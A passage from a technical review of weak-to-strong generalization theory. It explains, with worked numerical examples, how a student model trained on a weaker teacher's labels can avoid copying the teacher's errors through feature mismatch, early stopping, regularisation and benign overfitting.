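- d_shared is the number of dimensions they have in common. Directions that only partly coincide count in part, by the squared cosine of the angle between them, so two directions 60 degrees apart count as a quarter.
- n is the number of labels the teacher trained on, each with random noise of variance σ².
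- N is the number of weak labels the student trains on.

The teacher's predictions would vary from one sample of noisy labels to the next, and this variance is the part of its error that the noise causes:

teacher variance = σ² × d_w / (n − d_w − 1)

student variance = σ² × [d_shared + (d_s / N) × (d_w − d_shared)] / (n − d_w − 1)

In a feature direction that both models share, the noise gave the teacher a slightly wrong weight, and the student learns that weight from the teacher's labels. More weak labels only help the student copy the wrong weight more precisely. In a direction that the student lacks, the teacher's error is unrelated to any of the student's features, so it acts like fresh random noise on each label. A linear model with d_s weights and N examples retains a fraction d_s/N of such noise, which shrinks as N grows.

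Dong and colleagues give the example of identifying a car's brand. Suppose the teacher relies on the car's shape and the student on its logo. The teacher may have learned a wrong rule about a headlight shape from noisy training labels. If cars of every brand can have that headlight shape, the teacher's mistakes follow a fixed rule but look random given only the logo, as in co-training.

### An example with chosen dimensions

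Take a teacher with 200 dimensions that trains on 401 labels, with a noise variance of 1. Then n − d_w − 1 is 200, and the teacher's variance is 200/200 = 1. The table gives the student's variance for different amounts of overlap:

| Student's dimensions | Shared with teacher | 1,000 weak labels | 10,000 weak labels | Unlimited weak labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0 |
| 100 | 10 | 0.145 | 0.06 | 0.05 |
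| 100 | 90 | 0.505 | 0.456 | 0.45 |
| 300 | 200 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

With 10 shared dimensions, the student removes most of the teacher's variance, and more weak labels help a lot. With 90, it removes about half, and more labels hardly help. The student in the last row has all of the teacher's features and 100 more, and it removes none of the variance, however many weak labels it gets.

If a copy of the student model with 100 dimensions were trained directly on the 401 labels used to train the teacher, its variance would be 100/(401 − 100 − 1), or 0.33. The student with 10 shared dimensions does better than this, but the student with 90 does worse, even though it beats its teacher. In the second case, anyone who still had the original labels would do better to train the student on them directly.

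Dong and colleagues found the same pattern in simulations with these numbers of dimensions, and their measurements closely followed the formulas. But when they reduced the label noise until it was about as small as the error from the models' imperfect features, the student could fail to beat its teacher. The theorem shows only that the student's error from imperfect features is at most the teacher's plus a term for the flaws in the student's own features, so it does not guarantee that the student reduces this error.

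### Evidence from trained models

To test the theory on real images, the researchers trained five ResNet image classifiers to estimate people's ages from photographs and used them as teachers for CLIP, a model pretrained on captioned images. CLIP tended to recover more of the performance gap when a smaller share of the teacher's dimensions overlapped with its own.

The overlap estimates behind this finding are weak evidence for it. The features of two networks have no common coordinates, so Dong and colleagues lined them up with a random rotation. This cannot show whether two features respond to the same thing in a photograph, so the estimates depend only on the numbers of dimensions. For the 50-layer ResNet teacher, multiplying the two models' intrinsic dimensions and dividing by the smaller of their total feature counts gives 443 × 522 / 768 = 301.1, and the published estimate is 301.06.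 The same calculation reproduces the estimates for the other four teachers to within 0.2%.

As a result, the estimated overlap is about 0.87 of the teacher's dimensions for both teachers with 512 features and 0.58 for all three with 2,048. The experiment therefore compares narrow teachers with wide ones, and any other difference between the two groups could explain the result. Kernels would allow a real comparison of the models, because they show how each one represents the same photographs.

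In a second experiment, which does not depend on these estimates, the researchers added noise to the labels in their training data. The student recovered a larger share of the gap as the noise increased. This happened with ages, coloured handwritten digits and the sentiment of film reviews, where they flipped up to 30% of the labels. The theory predicts this, because with more label noise, more of the teacher's error is of the kind a student can remove.

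The intrinsic dimensions also limit how much of the teacher's variance a student can inherit, whatever the true overlap, because the two models cannot share more dimensions than the student has. ELECTRA has 700 dimensions and the largest BERT teacher has 4,000, so the shared part is at most 17.5% of the teacher's variance. This reasoning applies only when the student has fewer dimensions than the teacher, so it does not cover CLIP with the two smallest teachers on the age task, where CLIP had 443 dimensions and the teachers had 150 and 194.

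### Whether the two models should be alike

In both theories, an error disappears if the student's features cannot express it. The theories seem to differ on the effect of overlap between the teacher's and student's features. In Xue and colleagues' theory, a teacher that covers more of the student's principal directions leaves less error to pass on, whereas in Dong and colleagues' theory every shared direction passes on some noise.

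The conflict mostly disappears once we separate bias, the error that remains after averaging over training samples, from variance. In the talk *Understanding Post-training through the Lens of Intrinsic Dimension*, Dong places the work of Xue and colleagues among explanations based on bias, and the work on intrinsic dimension among those based on variance. If the student has a direction that matters for the task but the teacher lacks it, the weak labels contain no information about it, and the student doesn't learn to use it. If the teacher also has the direction, the student learns to use it but also picks up the noise in the teacher's weight.

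Whether the student is better off sharing a direction with the teacher depends on how much error the sharing adds and how much of the variation in the true answers the direction accounts for. In the example above, each shared direction adds about 1/200 = 0.005 to the student's error. The student is therefore better off with a teacher that has the direction if it accounts for 0.02 of the variation, but with one that lacks it if it accounts for only 0.001. The error from sharing a direction falls as the teacher trains on more labels, so similarity should do more harm when the teacher learned from few or noisy labels than when it learned from many good ones.

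It isn't clear which kind of error dominates in language models. Dong and colleagues point out that Burns and colleagues found better results on easier tasks, where both models probably have the features they need, which suggests that variance matters. They also cite Goel and colleagues' finding that gains tend to be smaller when the two models' errors are more similar, but similar errors don't have to come from shared features. Xu and colleagues see the variance result as consistent with their misfit theorem.

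### Weak labels that beat the true ones

In both theories, the student performs worse when trained on a teacher's labels than on correct ones. But Ildiz, Gozeten and colleagues (2024) show in *High-dimensional Analysis of Knowledge Distillation* that labels from the right teacher can train a better student than correct labels can, when the student has more features than training examples.

One of their simulations has 500 features but only 200 examples, so the student can't learn every direction fully. In a direction of strength λ, the weight it learns is on average a fraction λ/(λ + τ) of the weight in the labels, where τ takes the value that makes the 500 fractions add up to 200, the number of examples. A penalty causes the same kind of scaling, but here it comes from the shortage of data. The student therefore learns strong directions almost fully and weak ones hardly at all.

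True labels depend partly on the weak directions, which the student can't learn much about from 200 examples. Their effect on the labels disturbs the student's estimates of the strong directions, much as noise would. A teacher that uses the true weights for the strong directions and ignores the weakest ones removes this disturbance. The best possible teacher also exaggerates the strongest directions, which partly offsets the student's tendency to underestimate them. With either teacher, the PGR exceeds 1.

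Ildiz and colleagues construct these teachers from the true weights, so their result proves that such teachers exist but not that ordinary training produces them. When the strength of the features follows a power law, the student's error falls as a power of the number of examples, and even the best teacher lowers the error without changing the exponent. If the error falls as one over the square root of the number of examples, a teacher that cuts it by 20% has the same effect as about 56% more data.

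### If fine-tuning changes the features

These theories apply to a whole language model only if fine-tuning barely changes its features. When parameters move very little from their pretrained values, a network behaves almost like a linear model. Its features are then its gradients, which measure how much a small change in each parameter would change the output.

Xue and colleagues' results with Qwen-7B give this assumption some support, because the models' features measured before fine-tuning still predicted the students' errors afterwards. However, activations from all layers worked better than those from the final layer alone, which the researchers attributed to complicated changes across layers during fine-tuning. A correlation across teachers also cannot show that the features stayed fixed, since they could all have changed in similar ways.

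If training on weak labels gave the student a new feature that tracks the teacher's mistakes, a calculation from the original features would miss it and underestimate how many errors the student copies. The formulas also assume that teacher and student train on the same mix of data. Liu et al. (2026) prove in *Does Weak-to-Strong Generalization Happen Under Spurious Correlations?* that the gain may disappear when the mix differs.

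### If the student has all of the teacher's features

The last row of the variance table matches Burns and colleagues' finding that, with linear probes, a student with all of its teacher's features gained little.

This makes the results with larger students harder to explain. If a larger model had all of a smaller model's features plus some new ones, the formula for variance would predict no gain. But on most language tasks, larger students copied fewer of the teacher's errors.

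The larger model may organise the task differently and need fewer directions for it, as the intrinsic dimensions of ELECTRA and BERT suggest. Or it may have the teacher's features but represent them only weakly. The variance formula above assumes training without a penalty, so it counts a shared direction fully even if that direction is weak in the student. Dong and colleagues also derived a bound for training with a penalty, which gives more weight to shared directions that are strong in both models.

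Xue and colleagues' operation P_s makes a similar distinction. Suppose the teacher's error lies entirely along a direction with a λ of 0.01 in the student, and the penalty is 0.1. The student reproduces 9% of the error, so less than 1% of the squared error remains. If the penalty falls to 0.001, the student reproduces 91% of the error, and 83% of the squared error remains. How much of an error a student copies can therefore depend on how strongly the penalty shrinks the contribution of its weaker features, even when the features stay the same.

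## Early stopping and regularisation

A student that could represent all of its teacher's errors may still not copy them, because some patterns take much longer to learn than others. If training stops after the student has learned the task but before it has learned the errors, the student outperforms its teacher. A penalty on large weights can have a similar effect. Early stopping and weight penalties are both forms of regularisation, which is anything that keeps a model from fitting its training labels as closely as it could.

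### How training time separates the signal from the errors

Take a student that fits a linear model on fixed features by gradient descent, which repeatedly changes the weights in whatever way reduces the squared difference from the labels fastest. Let s be the strength of a principal direction (λ in the previous section). The larger s is, the more a change in that direction's weight reduces the loss, so the gap between student and teacher closes faster:

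rate at which the gap closes = s × remaining gap

The gap therefore shrinks exponentially. A student that starts with zero weights has, after training for time t, learned this fraction of whatever pattern the labels contain in that direction:

fraction learned = 1 − exp(−s × t)

Suppose the teacher's predictions contain the full true signal, of size 1, in a direction with s = 1. They also contain an error of size 0.5 in a direction with s = 0.01, so the teacher's squared error is 0.25. The student then develops as follows:

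| Time t | Signal learned | Error learned | Misfit | Student's squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 63% | 1% | 0.380 | 0.135 |
| 5 | 99% | 5% | 0.226 | 0.0006 |
| 10 | 100% | 10% | 0.205 | 0.002 |
| 100 | 100% | 63% | 0.034 | 0.100 |
| 1,000 | 100% | 100% | 0.000 | 0.250 |

At t = 5, the student's error is about 400 times smaller than the teacher's. With unlimited training time, it rises to the teacher's error of 0.25 because the student becomes a copy of the teacher. The student's misfit to the weak labels falls throughout training, so someone who can see only those labels cannot tell when the student has passed its best point.

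A penalty on large weights separates the two directions less sharply. By the formula in the previous section, the best penalty in this example (about 0.065) gives a squared error of 0.008, still 30 times lower than the teacher's.

Neither method works if the error lies in a stronger direction than the signal. If we move the error to a direction with s = 100, then by t = 0.05 the student has learned 99% of the error but only 5% of the signal. It is never more accurate than its teacher, however long it trains. The same reasoning may explain why the student models in Burns et al. learned errors on long prompts sooner than they learned a real model's errors, since prompt length is probably a strong direction in a language model's features.

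### A gain without any pretraining

*Weak-to-Strong Generalization Even in Random Feature Networks, Provably* (Medvedev, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) proves that early stopping can produce large gains in random feature networks, a very simple kind of model. These networks have two layers. The first computes features from the input using random weights that never change. Training adjusts only the second layer, which computes a weighted sum of the features.

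The teacher trains on unlimited correct labels, so all of its error comes from having too few features. The student has many more features of the same kind and trains only on the teacher's labels. Neither model is pretrained, so the student's gain can't come from prior knowledge of the task.

A teacher with few random features cannot represent the target function exactly, and its best approximation includes some complicated patterns that are not part of the target. In a much wider student network, these patterns lie in weak directions, so the student learns them slowly and training can stop before it has copied much of them.

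Medvedev and colleagues measure error on a scale where a model that always predicts zero has an error of 1. For networks with ReLU units, which replace negative values with zero, they prove that the student's error can fall to about the teacher's error raised to the power 1.49. The proof assumes that the random features behave like normally distributed variables. For linear units, the power is about 2. Ignoring constant factors, a teacher with an error of 0.01 could produce a student with an error of about 0.001 with ReLU units, or 0.0001 with linear units.

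### Why the gain is at most quadratic

Medvedev and colleagues also proved that, no matter when training stops, the student's error is at least three quarters of the square of the teacher's error.

A teacher with too few features also understates the signal. In the simplest case, a teacher with squared error L predicts a fraction 1 − L of the signal and adds an unrelated pattern with a squared size of L(1 − L). If L is 0.1, the teacher predicts nine tenths of the signal. The missing tenth contributes 0.01 to its squared error, and the unrelated pattern contributes the other 0.09.

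Early stopping can remove the 0.09, but it can't restore the missing tenth of the signal, because the labels do not contain it and a student that starts from zero does not go beyond its labels in any direction. This leaves the student with an error of 0.01, which is L². The noisy-feature example in the previous section follows the same rule, with a teacher error of 0.40 and a student error of 0.16.

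A geometric argument covers the general case. At any time, the student has learned some fraction between 0 and 1 of each component of the teacher's predictions. If we picture functions as points, all such students lie inside the ball whose diameter runs from zero to the teacher. When the teacher has made the best possible use of its features, the distance from the truth to this ball is

½ × (√(1 + 3L) − √(1 − L))

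For small L this is close to L, so the squared error is at least about L². The squared distance is never less than ¾L².

The limit depends on two conditions, one of which is that the teacher has made the best use of its features. The teacher in the opening example had not, since it could have lowered its error just by scaling down all its predictions. Its student's error of 0.0006 is therefore far below 0.0625, the square of 0.25.

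The other condition is that the student starts from zero. A pretrained model may already give good answers before it sees a weak label, in which case its predictions need not be fractions of the teacher's. The quadratic limit therefore does not apply directly to language models.

### How long the student can train before it loses the gain

Oliveira and Paquette showed that a student can reach the quadratic limit, assuming it is infinitely wide and the features behave like normally distributed variables. They split the student's error into bias, which includes any signal the student has not yet learned, and variance, which comes from the teacher's particular set of random features. During training, bias falls and variance rises. In the long run the two add up to the teacher's error, but partway through training both can be much smaller than that error.

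In this setting, the inputs are points on a sphere in d dimensions, and each pattern has a degree. A pattern of degree 1 is a weighted sum of a point's coordinates, one of degree 2 involves products of two coordinates, and so on. Each extra degree multiplies the time needed to learn a pattern by about d, so when d is large, the student learns simple patterns long before complicated ones.

Suppose the target has degree 2 and the teacher has d⁵ features, which gives it an error of order d⁻³. The table shows what happens at different stopping times, leaving out constants and logarithms. (ReLU networks of this kind cannot express odd degrees above 1.)

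| Student has learned patterns up to degree | Training time | Student's error | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | d² | 1 | Far worse than the teacher |
| 2 | d³ | d⁻⁶ | Quadratic gain |
| 4 | d⁵ | d⁻⁵ | Smaller gain |
| 6 | d⁷ | d⁻³ | No gain beyond a constant factor |

For a general formula, let the teacher have d^α features, let k be the target's degree, and let γ be the highest degree that the student has learned when it stops. If α is at most k, the teacher cannot represent the target, and both models have large errors at every stopping time. If α is greater than k, there are four cases:

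- When γ is below k, the student has not learned the target.
- When γ is between k and (α + k)/2, the gain is quadratic, apart from a possible logarithmic factor at the upper boundary.
- When γ is between (α + k)/2 and α, the student's error is the teacher's error raised to a power between 1 and 2.
- When γ is α or more, the student has copied the teacher's error.

The student does not have to stop training at exactly the right moment, because it takes many times longer to learn the teacher's errors than to learn the target. Stopping anywhere between those two times gives a substantial gain.

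Targets that mix simple and complicated patterns are harder. Suppose the target in the table has an added component of degree 4 that makes up a share d⁻⁵ of its squared size. If the student stops after degree 2, it misses this component and has an error of order d⁻⁵. If it continues to degree 4, it copies enough of the teacher's error that its own error is again of order d⁻⁵. No stopping time brings the error down to d⁻⁶, although either component alone would allow a quadratic gain.

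Early stopping also cannot recover parts of the target that the teacher was unable to represent. If the teacher has only d³ features and a share 1/d of the target has degree 4, the teacher misses almost all of the degree-4 part. The teacher's error and the best possible student's error are then both of order 1/d.

### Penalties that make up for a badly tuned teacher

Early stopping limits the student's weights indirectly, whereas ridge regression does so directly, by adding a penalty proportional to the sum of the squared weights. *On the Mechanisms of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Moniri and Hassani, 2025) analyses a teacher and a student both trained with ridge regression. The two models have the same features, and every direction is equally strong, so learning speed doesn't separate signal from error.

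The student can still improve on the teacher if the teacher's own penalty was too small. Suppose the teacher fits a true function of squared size 1 with no penalty, using twice as many labels as it has features, and each label has noise of variance 1. The teacher learns the true function plus random errors with a total squared size of 1. A student with unlimited weak labels and a penalty of 1 halves the teacher's predictions. Losing half of the signal adds 0.25 to the student's squared error, and the remaining noise adds another 0.25. The total is 0.5, half of the teacher's squared error.

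If the teacher had used the best penalty for its own data, its error would have been 0.41, lower than any student's. Moniri and Hassani prove that, in general, a student cannot beat a teacher whose penalty is at or above the best value. If the teacher's penalty is below that value and the student has more examples than features, the student beats the teacher with any small enough penalty of its own. A student with fewer examples than features loses some of the information in the labels. It can beat the teacher only if the teacher's penalty is far enough below the best value, and it may need its own penalty to be above some minimum.

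This kind of gain may not matter for classification. The student in the example halves all of the teacher's predictions, so their signs stay the same. If the sign decided the class, the student would make the same mistakes as the teacher, even though its squared error is half the teacher's.

Moniri and Hassani also analysed a student that penalises some directions more than others. A student that penalises the directions relevant to the task lightly and the rest heavily can outperform even a teacher with the best uniform penalty. For example, if the true function uses only one of ten directions and the teacher's noise is spread evenly over all ten, a heavy penalty on the other nine removes most of the noise without weakening the signal. The student needs features or a penalty that suit the task, which good pretraining might provide.

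### Reducing variance and reducing bias

A scaling law describes how fast a model's error falls as its training data grows. Weak labels did not improve the scaling law in Ildiz and colleagues' linear models, which had no penalty. *Improved Scaling Laws via Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Ridge Regression* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) shows that weak labels can improve it in random feature networks with a penalty. As in the previous section, variance here includes only error caused by noise in the teacher's training labels, so the errors that Oliveira and Paquette attribute to the teacher's random features count as bias.

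A student can reduce variance by fitting fewer directions than its teacher. Suppose a teacher trains on a million labels with noise of variance 1. If it fits k directions, its variance is about k divided by a million, and the directions it leaves out add about 1/k² in bias. A teacher with too small a penalty might fit 100,000 directions, which gives it a variance of 0.1 and almost no bias. A student that fits only the strongest 100 directions inherits only the noise in those, so its variance and bias are both 0.0001.

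Wu, Chen and colleagues prove that when variance dominates the teacher's error, a student with a suitable size and regularisation penalty can always improve on the teacher's scaling law. The student can reach the best possible scaling law even if the teacher's error does not fall as the teacher gets more data.

Reducing bias is possible under narrower conditions. The student must have more features than the teacher, the target must be fairly smooth, and the amount of data and the regularisation penalties must stay within several limits. The student can then achieve a better scaling law than its teacher, even if the teacher trained on clean labels.

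If the teacher has both the best penalty and enough features, no student improves on the teacher's scaling law. This is consistent with the quadratic gains above, because the teacher there was the best possible only for a fixed, small number of features, whereas Wu, Chen and colleagues also choose the number of features.

Their results also complicate the usual idea of a strong student as one that is less restricted than its teacher. With unlimited weak labels, a student improves the scaling law only if it has fewer features than its teacher, because nothing else then limits how many directions it fits.

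### More weak labels as more training time

In the examples so far, time means the amount of training. When a student sees each example only once, the number of weak labels it has seen also determines how long it has trained. *What Makes a Strong Model?* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) analyses this case for linear models. The student copies the teacher's full error in the directions it has learned. If it has learned each remaining direction to at most a fraction δ, it inherits a share of order δ² of the squared error there. In the opening example at t = 5, δ was 5%, so the student inherited only about 0.25% of the squared error in those directions.

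If both models can represent the task and the task lies in a small number of directions, the student's PGR approaches 1 as the teacher's training set grows, provided that early stopping is well chosen. In a simulation with 100 features, the number of directions that the task used varied from 1 to 50. The student's error was lowest partway through training, and stopping early mattered most when the task used few directions.

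The analysis also applies to self-distillation, in which a model trains on the labels of another model with the same architecture. The student still gains, so the benefit of early stopping does not require a stronger student. Early stopping alone therefore can't explain why larger students copied fewer errors in Burns and colleagues' experiments. Wu, Zhang and colleagues suggest that a student's strength depends partly on how compactly its features represent the task. If a larger model concentrates the task in a few strong directions, it can learn the task before it learns much of the teacher's error.

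All of these theories use fixed features. *From Linear to Nonlinear* (Oh, Song and Yun, 2025) studies a student that learns its features during training. The student is a small image-style network, and its teacher is linear. According to Oliveira and Paquette, early stopping also helps in this setting when data is plentiful.

### Accuracy during training in language models

In experiments with language models, Burns and colleagues found that a student only a little larger than its teacher usually kept gaining accuracy on the true labels throughout training. When the student was much larger, its accuracy often rose at first and then fell well before the end of a single pass through the data. The student was probably learning the teacher's mistakes as a general pattern, as the single-pass analysis predicts. Repeated exposure to the same wrong labels can't explain the fall, because the student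 had not yet seen any example twice.

To estimate how much training past the best point hurt the student, the researchers compared its final performance with its performance at that point, which they identified using the true test labels. Stopping at the best point raised PGR by about 15 percentage points on the language tasks and about 5 on reward modelling. These figures slightly overstate the gain, because the highest of many noisy scores is partly luck.

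The small benefit of early stopping on reward modelling suggests that overtraining was not the main problem there. Performance gap recovered (PGR) was usually around 0.1, and even stopping at the best point would have left more than four fifths of the gap unrecovered. Either the students learned the teacher's errors about as fast as the task, or the weak labels contained too little of what the students needed to learn.

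This stopping rule requires the correct answers, which would not be available in the situation the experiment represents. The obvious substitute is to hold back some weak labels and stop when the student predicts them best. On the language tasks, this gave only about a third of the benefit. It can fail because, as in the opening example, the student keeps getting closer to the teacher while copying its errors, so its score on held-out weak labels keeps improving after training should have stopped.

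A small set of carefully checked answers would be a better guide, if people can check any, but it would have to be large enough to detect small changes in accuracy. With 200 questions and an accuracy near 80%, the standard error is almost three percentage points.

The theories do not provide a stopping time either. The best time depends on how strong the signal and the errors are in the student's features, and measuring that requires knowing which parts of the teacher's predictions are errors.

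### Why weight decay and dropout did not help

Although early stopping could add 15 points, Burns and colleagues saw no significant improvement from two other forms of regularisation: stronger weight decay, which shrinks all of a model's weights slightly at each step, and dropout, which switches off random units during training. They did not establish why, but the linear models suggest some reasons.

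In the linear models, the student's weights start at zero, so shrinking them keeps the student close to where it started. Fine-tuning starts from pretrained weights, and weight decay pulls these towards zero, so it counteracts what the model learned in pretraining as well as the teacher's errors. Penalising distance from the pretrained weights would be closer to the theory.

Weight decay also has little effect in a short training run. With a learning rate of 0.00001 and a decay setting of 0.1, both plausible values for fine-tuning, each step shrinks the weights by one part in a million. A thousand steps shrink them by 0.1%.

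In a linear model with uncorrelated features, dropout that removes each feature 20% of the time shrinks every pattern by 20%, whether it is strong or weak. The student therefore keeps the same proportion of the teacher's errors as of the signal. Dropout is more complicated in a deep network, but there is no obvious reason for it to favour the signal.

The difference between the methods matters most when the student learns the errors almost as fast as the task. If the error in the opening example had a strength of 0.5 instead of 0.01, the best stopping time would reduce the squared error from 0.25 to about 0.12, the best penalty would reduce it to 0.15, and the best dropout rate would reduce it to 0.20. Choosing these settings again requires correct labels.

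## Why a student can fit wrong labels and still improve

Early stopping and weight penalties keep a student from fitting all of its weak labels. But a student can fit every label, including the wrong ones, and still be more accurate than its teacher on new inputs. This can happen if the student memorises the wrong labels in a way that hardly affects its other answers, or if it has too few examples to reconstruct the teacher's rule.

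### Memorising labels without harm

A model is overparameterised if it has more adjustable weights than training examples. Such a linear model can usually fit any set of labels with many different settings of its weights. Of these settings, gradient descent starting from zero finds the one with the smallest sum of squared weights, called the minimum-norm solution. *Benign Overfitting for General Norms and Distributions* (2026) defines benign overfitting as when a minimum-norm solution fits noisy labels and still performs about as well as the true weights.

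Suppose a student trains on 100 examples, with one strong feature that indicates the correct label and 10,000 weak features unrelated to it. Each example's pattern of weak features barely overlaps with any other's. To memorise a wrong label, the student adds a small multiple of that example's pattern to its weights. If this moves the prediction for that example by 1, it moves the prediction for a new input by only about 1/√10,000, or 0.01, in a random direction. Even if the student does this for all 100 examples, the random shifts add up to only about 0.1. With 400 weak features, they would add up to about 0.5.

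Memorisation is harmless when it spreads over many weak features and the true feature is strong enough for the student to learn it as well. *A Function-Space Stability Boundary for Generalization in Interpolating Learning Systems* (2026) explains that changing one training label can then change the model noticeably, but mostly in directions that have little effect on the average prediction.

The shifts cancel in this example because they are unrelated to one another. Errors that correlate with a strong feature, such as prompt length, do not cancel.

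### Learning from a teacher that barely beats chance

Wu and Sahai (2025) prove in *Provable Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Benign Overfitting* that a student can become almost perfectly accurate while fitting every label from a teacher that is barely better than chance. They use a spiked-covariance model, in which a few features vary much more than the rest. The true label is the sign of one of these high-variance features.

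The teacher fits a small number of correct labels exactly, using the minimum-norm solution. It then labels a larger set of inputs, and the student fits those labels in the same way. The teacher's features are a subset of the student's, so the student could copy the teacher perfectly. But the true feature stands out less among the teacher's features than among the student's. In one of the paper's simulations, the student has 2,500 features, about ten of which have roughly 25 times the variance of the others. The teacher has 239 features, all with about the same variance, and only 50 correct labels with which to find the true one.

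The proof splits the student's score for a new input into two parts:

score = survival × true feature + contamination × noise

The noise has the same variance as the true feature and is independent of it. The student's accuracy then depends only on the ratio of the two coefficients:

accuracy = ½ + arctan(survival / contamination) / π

A ratio of 0.1 gives 53% accuracy, a ratio of 1 gives 75% and a ratio of 10 gives 97%.

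To see what decides the ratio, let w be the correlation between the teacher's score and the true feature. A teacher with a w of 0.1 is right about 53% of the time. Let the student have m weak labels and d features, of which s are favoured, and let λ be the variance of a favoured feature relative to an ordinary one. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the student succeeds if m × w² is much larger than both of these:

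- s, so that the true feature stands out from the other favoured ones
- d/λ², so that it stands out from the combined effect of all the ordinary ones.

As the problem grows, the student's accuracy approaches 100% if both conditions hold and 50% if either clearly fails. These are the two phases. If w is 0.1 and there are ten favoured features, the first condition alone requires far more than 1,000 weak labels.

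The teacher's errors follow from its weights, so they are not random. But most of those weights are on features that are weak for the student, and the student has too few labels to learn much about them. The teacher also relies slightly on the true feature, which lies in one of the student's strongest directions, so the student learns to use that feature.

This explains how the student can succeed even though it has all of the teacher's features, something Burns and colleagues' linear probes achieved only to a limited extent. The student in the theorem has far fewer labels than features, and its features emphasise the right direction more than the teacher's do. If the two models have equally good features, the theorem gives no case in which a near-random teacher produces an accurate student.

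The theorem also sets an upper limit on the number of weak labels. Wu and Sahai expect a student trained by gradient descent to copy its teacher once it has many more labels than features. They expect copying to start sooner if the features the teacher wrongly relies on are of intermediate strength for the student, rather than among its weakest.

In simulations, the student's accuracy rose with the number of weak labels in the cases where the theory predicts success, but it did not jump sharply from chance to 100%. The theorem describes the limit of very large problems, while the simulations used at most about 160 weak labels. The theorem also assumes that the answer depends on a single favoured feature. If it depended on several, the student's accuracy would settle below 100%.

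A simpler student did significantly better than the one that fit every label. It averaged the examples with each label, so it behaved much like a student stopped after a few steps of gradient descent. Overfitting in these cases therefore hurt the student's performance, but not enough to stop it from beating its teacher.

### A student with no advantage except fewer examples

In *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Zeinalpour and Najafi give the student the same features as its teacher, rather than better ones. Both models are linear, are trained without a weight penalty, and fit their labels exactly. The student can differ from its teacher only because it has fewer examples than features.

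The simplest case has d equally strong features. The student's m examples span a random m-dimensional subspace of the possible weights. The minimum-norm student keeps the part of the teacher's weights that lies in this subspace and sets the rest to zero. It therefore makes two errors. It loses the part of the truth outside the subspace, and it keeps the part of the teacher's error inside it. These two errors are at right angles, so their squares add up. A random subspace contains, on average, a fraction m/d of the squared length of any fixed vector. If the subspace is independent of the teacher's error, then:

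expected student error = (1 − m/d) × |truth|² + (m/d) × |teacher error|²

The first squared length, |truth|², is also the error of a model that always predicts zero, so the student's error is a weighted average of that model's error and the teacher's. For example, suppose |truth|² is 1, the teacher's error is 0.4, and the student has one example for every four features. The student's error is then 0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 0.4 = 0.85, more than twice the teacher's. The student beats its teacher only if the teacher is worse than the model that always predicts zero, and in that case the student is also worse than that model.

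A real gain requires the subspace to keep a larger share of the truth than of the error. In Zeinalpour and Najafi's model, this happens because features differ in strength, with variance 1/i^α along the i-th direction. A random sample of inputs captures strong directions better than weak ones. On average, the student therefore keeps more of the teacher's weights in the strong directions, where most of the signal is, and less in the weak ones, which contain much of the teacher's noise.

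When the model is very large and α is between 1 and 2, the student beats its teacher if the number of examples is any fixed share of the number of features below 100%. When α is between 2 and about 2.4, that share must also exceed a threshold. In both ranges, a student with at least as many examples as features copies its teacher exactly.

The gains are moderate. If the student has many examples, but only a tiny fraction as many as there are features, the formulas imply that it removes a share 2 − α of the teacher's error, or 20% when α is 1.8. If the teacher had half as many labels as features, the reduction peaks at roughly 27%, when the student has about one example for every six features. It then shrinks to zero as the number of examples approaches the number of features.

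Simulations with 400 features and 200 noisy labels for the teacher matched the theory closely. With an α of 1.8 and a noise variance of 0.5, the student started to beat its teacher at about 17 examples. By the formulas, the teacher's error was about 0.9, compared with 1.9 for predicting zero, so the teacher had learned something useful. With a noise variance of 2, the student beat its teacher at every sample size, but the teacher's error was then about 3.6, which is worse than predicting zero, so a student could beat it by learning almost nothing.

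The result also depends on the teacher having no weight penalty. In this setting, the best penalty would give the teacher the most accurate linear estimate, on average, that its noisy labels allow. The student has no other information about the truth, so it could not improve on that estimate. As in Moniri and Hassani's analysis, the student makes up for the teacher's insufficient regularisation.

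Zeinalpour and Najafi also study students that do have an advantage over their teacher. The models use random features, as in Medvedev and colleagues' work, and the teacher's errors come from having too few of them. The student must have more features than the teacher to improve on it. Its gain then depends on the smaller of two numbers, its examples or its features. That number must be large enough for the student to learn the signal but small enough to keep it from learning much of the teacher's error. Increasing the larger number reduces the noise in what the student learns.

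This can make the effect of extra labels hard to predict. In one example, the inputs have 400 dimensions, 20 of which matter. The teacher has 16 random features and the student has 320. The formulas predict a gain with about 45 to 143 weak labels, no gain between 143 and about 650, and a gain again above that. Below 143, the shortage of labels filters out the teacher's error. Above 650, the student's 320 features filter it out. In between, the student has close to one label per feature, and fitting the labels makes its predictions very unstable.

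### Harmless and harmful overfitting in a nonlinear student

The students discussed so far are linear models on fixed features. In *From Linear to Nonlinear*, Oh, Song and Yun analyse a student that learns its features, a two-layer ReLU network. Each input has three parts, two with signals about the true class and one with noise. An easy signal always looks the same for a given class. A hard signal comes in two opposite versions for the same class, which cancel out in a linear model.

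The teacher is linear, so it learns the easy signals and guesses on inputs that have only hard ones. Inputs with only hard signals make up 30% of the simulated data, so the teacher should be right about 85% of the time, and it scored 85.1%. The student can use different units for the two versions of a hard signal. It learns hard signals from inputs that also contain an easy signal, which the teacher labels correctly. Shin and colleagues describe this overlap between easy and hard signals.

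When data is scarce, the student fits its labels mainly by memorising the noise in each input. Whether this is harmless depends on a ratio:

n × b² × h⁴ / (σ⁴ × d)

Here n is the number of weak labels, b is the share of inputs with both kinds of signal, h is the strength of the hard signal, σ² is the noise variance in each dimension and d is the number of dimensions. The amount the student learns about the hard signal grows in proportion to n × b × h², while the effect of memorised noise on a new input grows in proportion to σ² × √(n × d). Dividing the first by the second and squaring the result gives the ratio, which plays the same role as survival and contamination in the linear model.

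If the ratio is above a certain constant, the student fits every label and its test error is close to zero. The student still fits every label when the ratio is below a smaller constant, but its test error is then at least 12% of the share of inputs with only hard signals. The teacher's error is 50% of that share, so the theorem doesn't rule out the student improving on the teacher even when overfitting is harmful. Halving the strength of the hard signal multiplies the number of labels needed by 16.

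The simulations used 2,000 dimensions. With 75 weak labels, the ratio was about 0.5, and the student fitted every label but stayed close to its teacher's accuracy. With 2,000 weak labels, the ratio was about 13.5, and the student became more accurate than its teacher.

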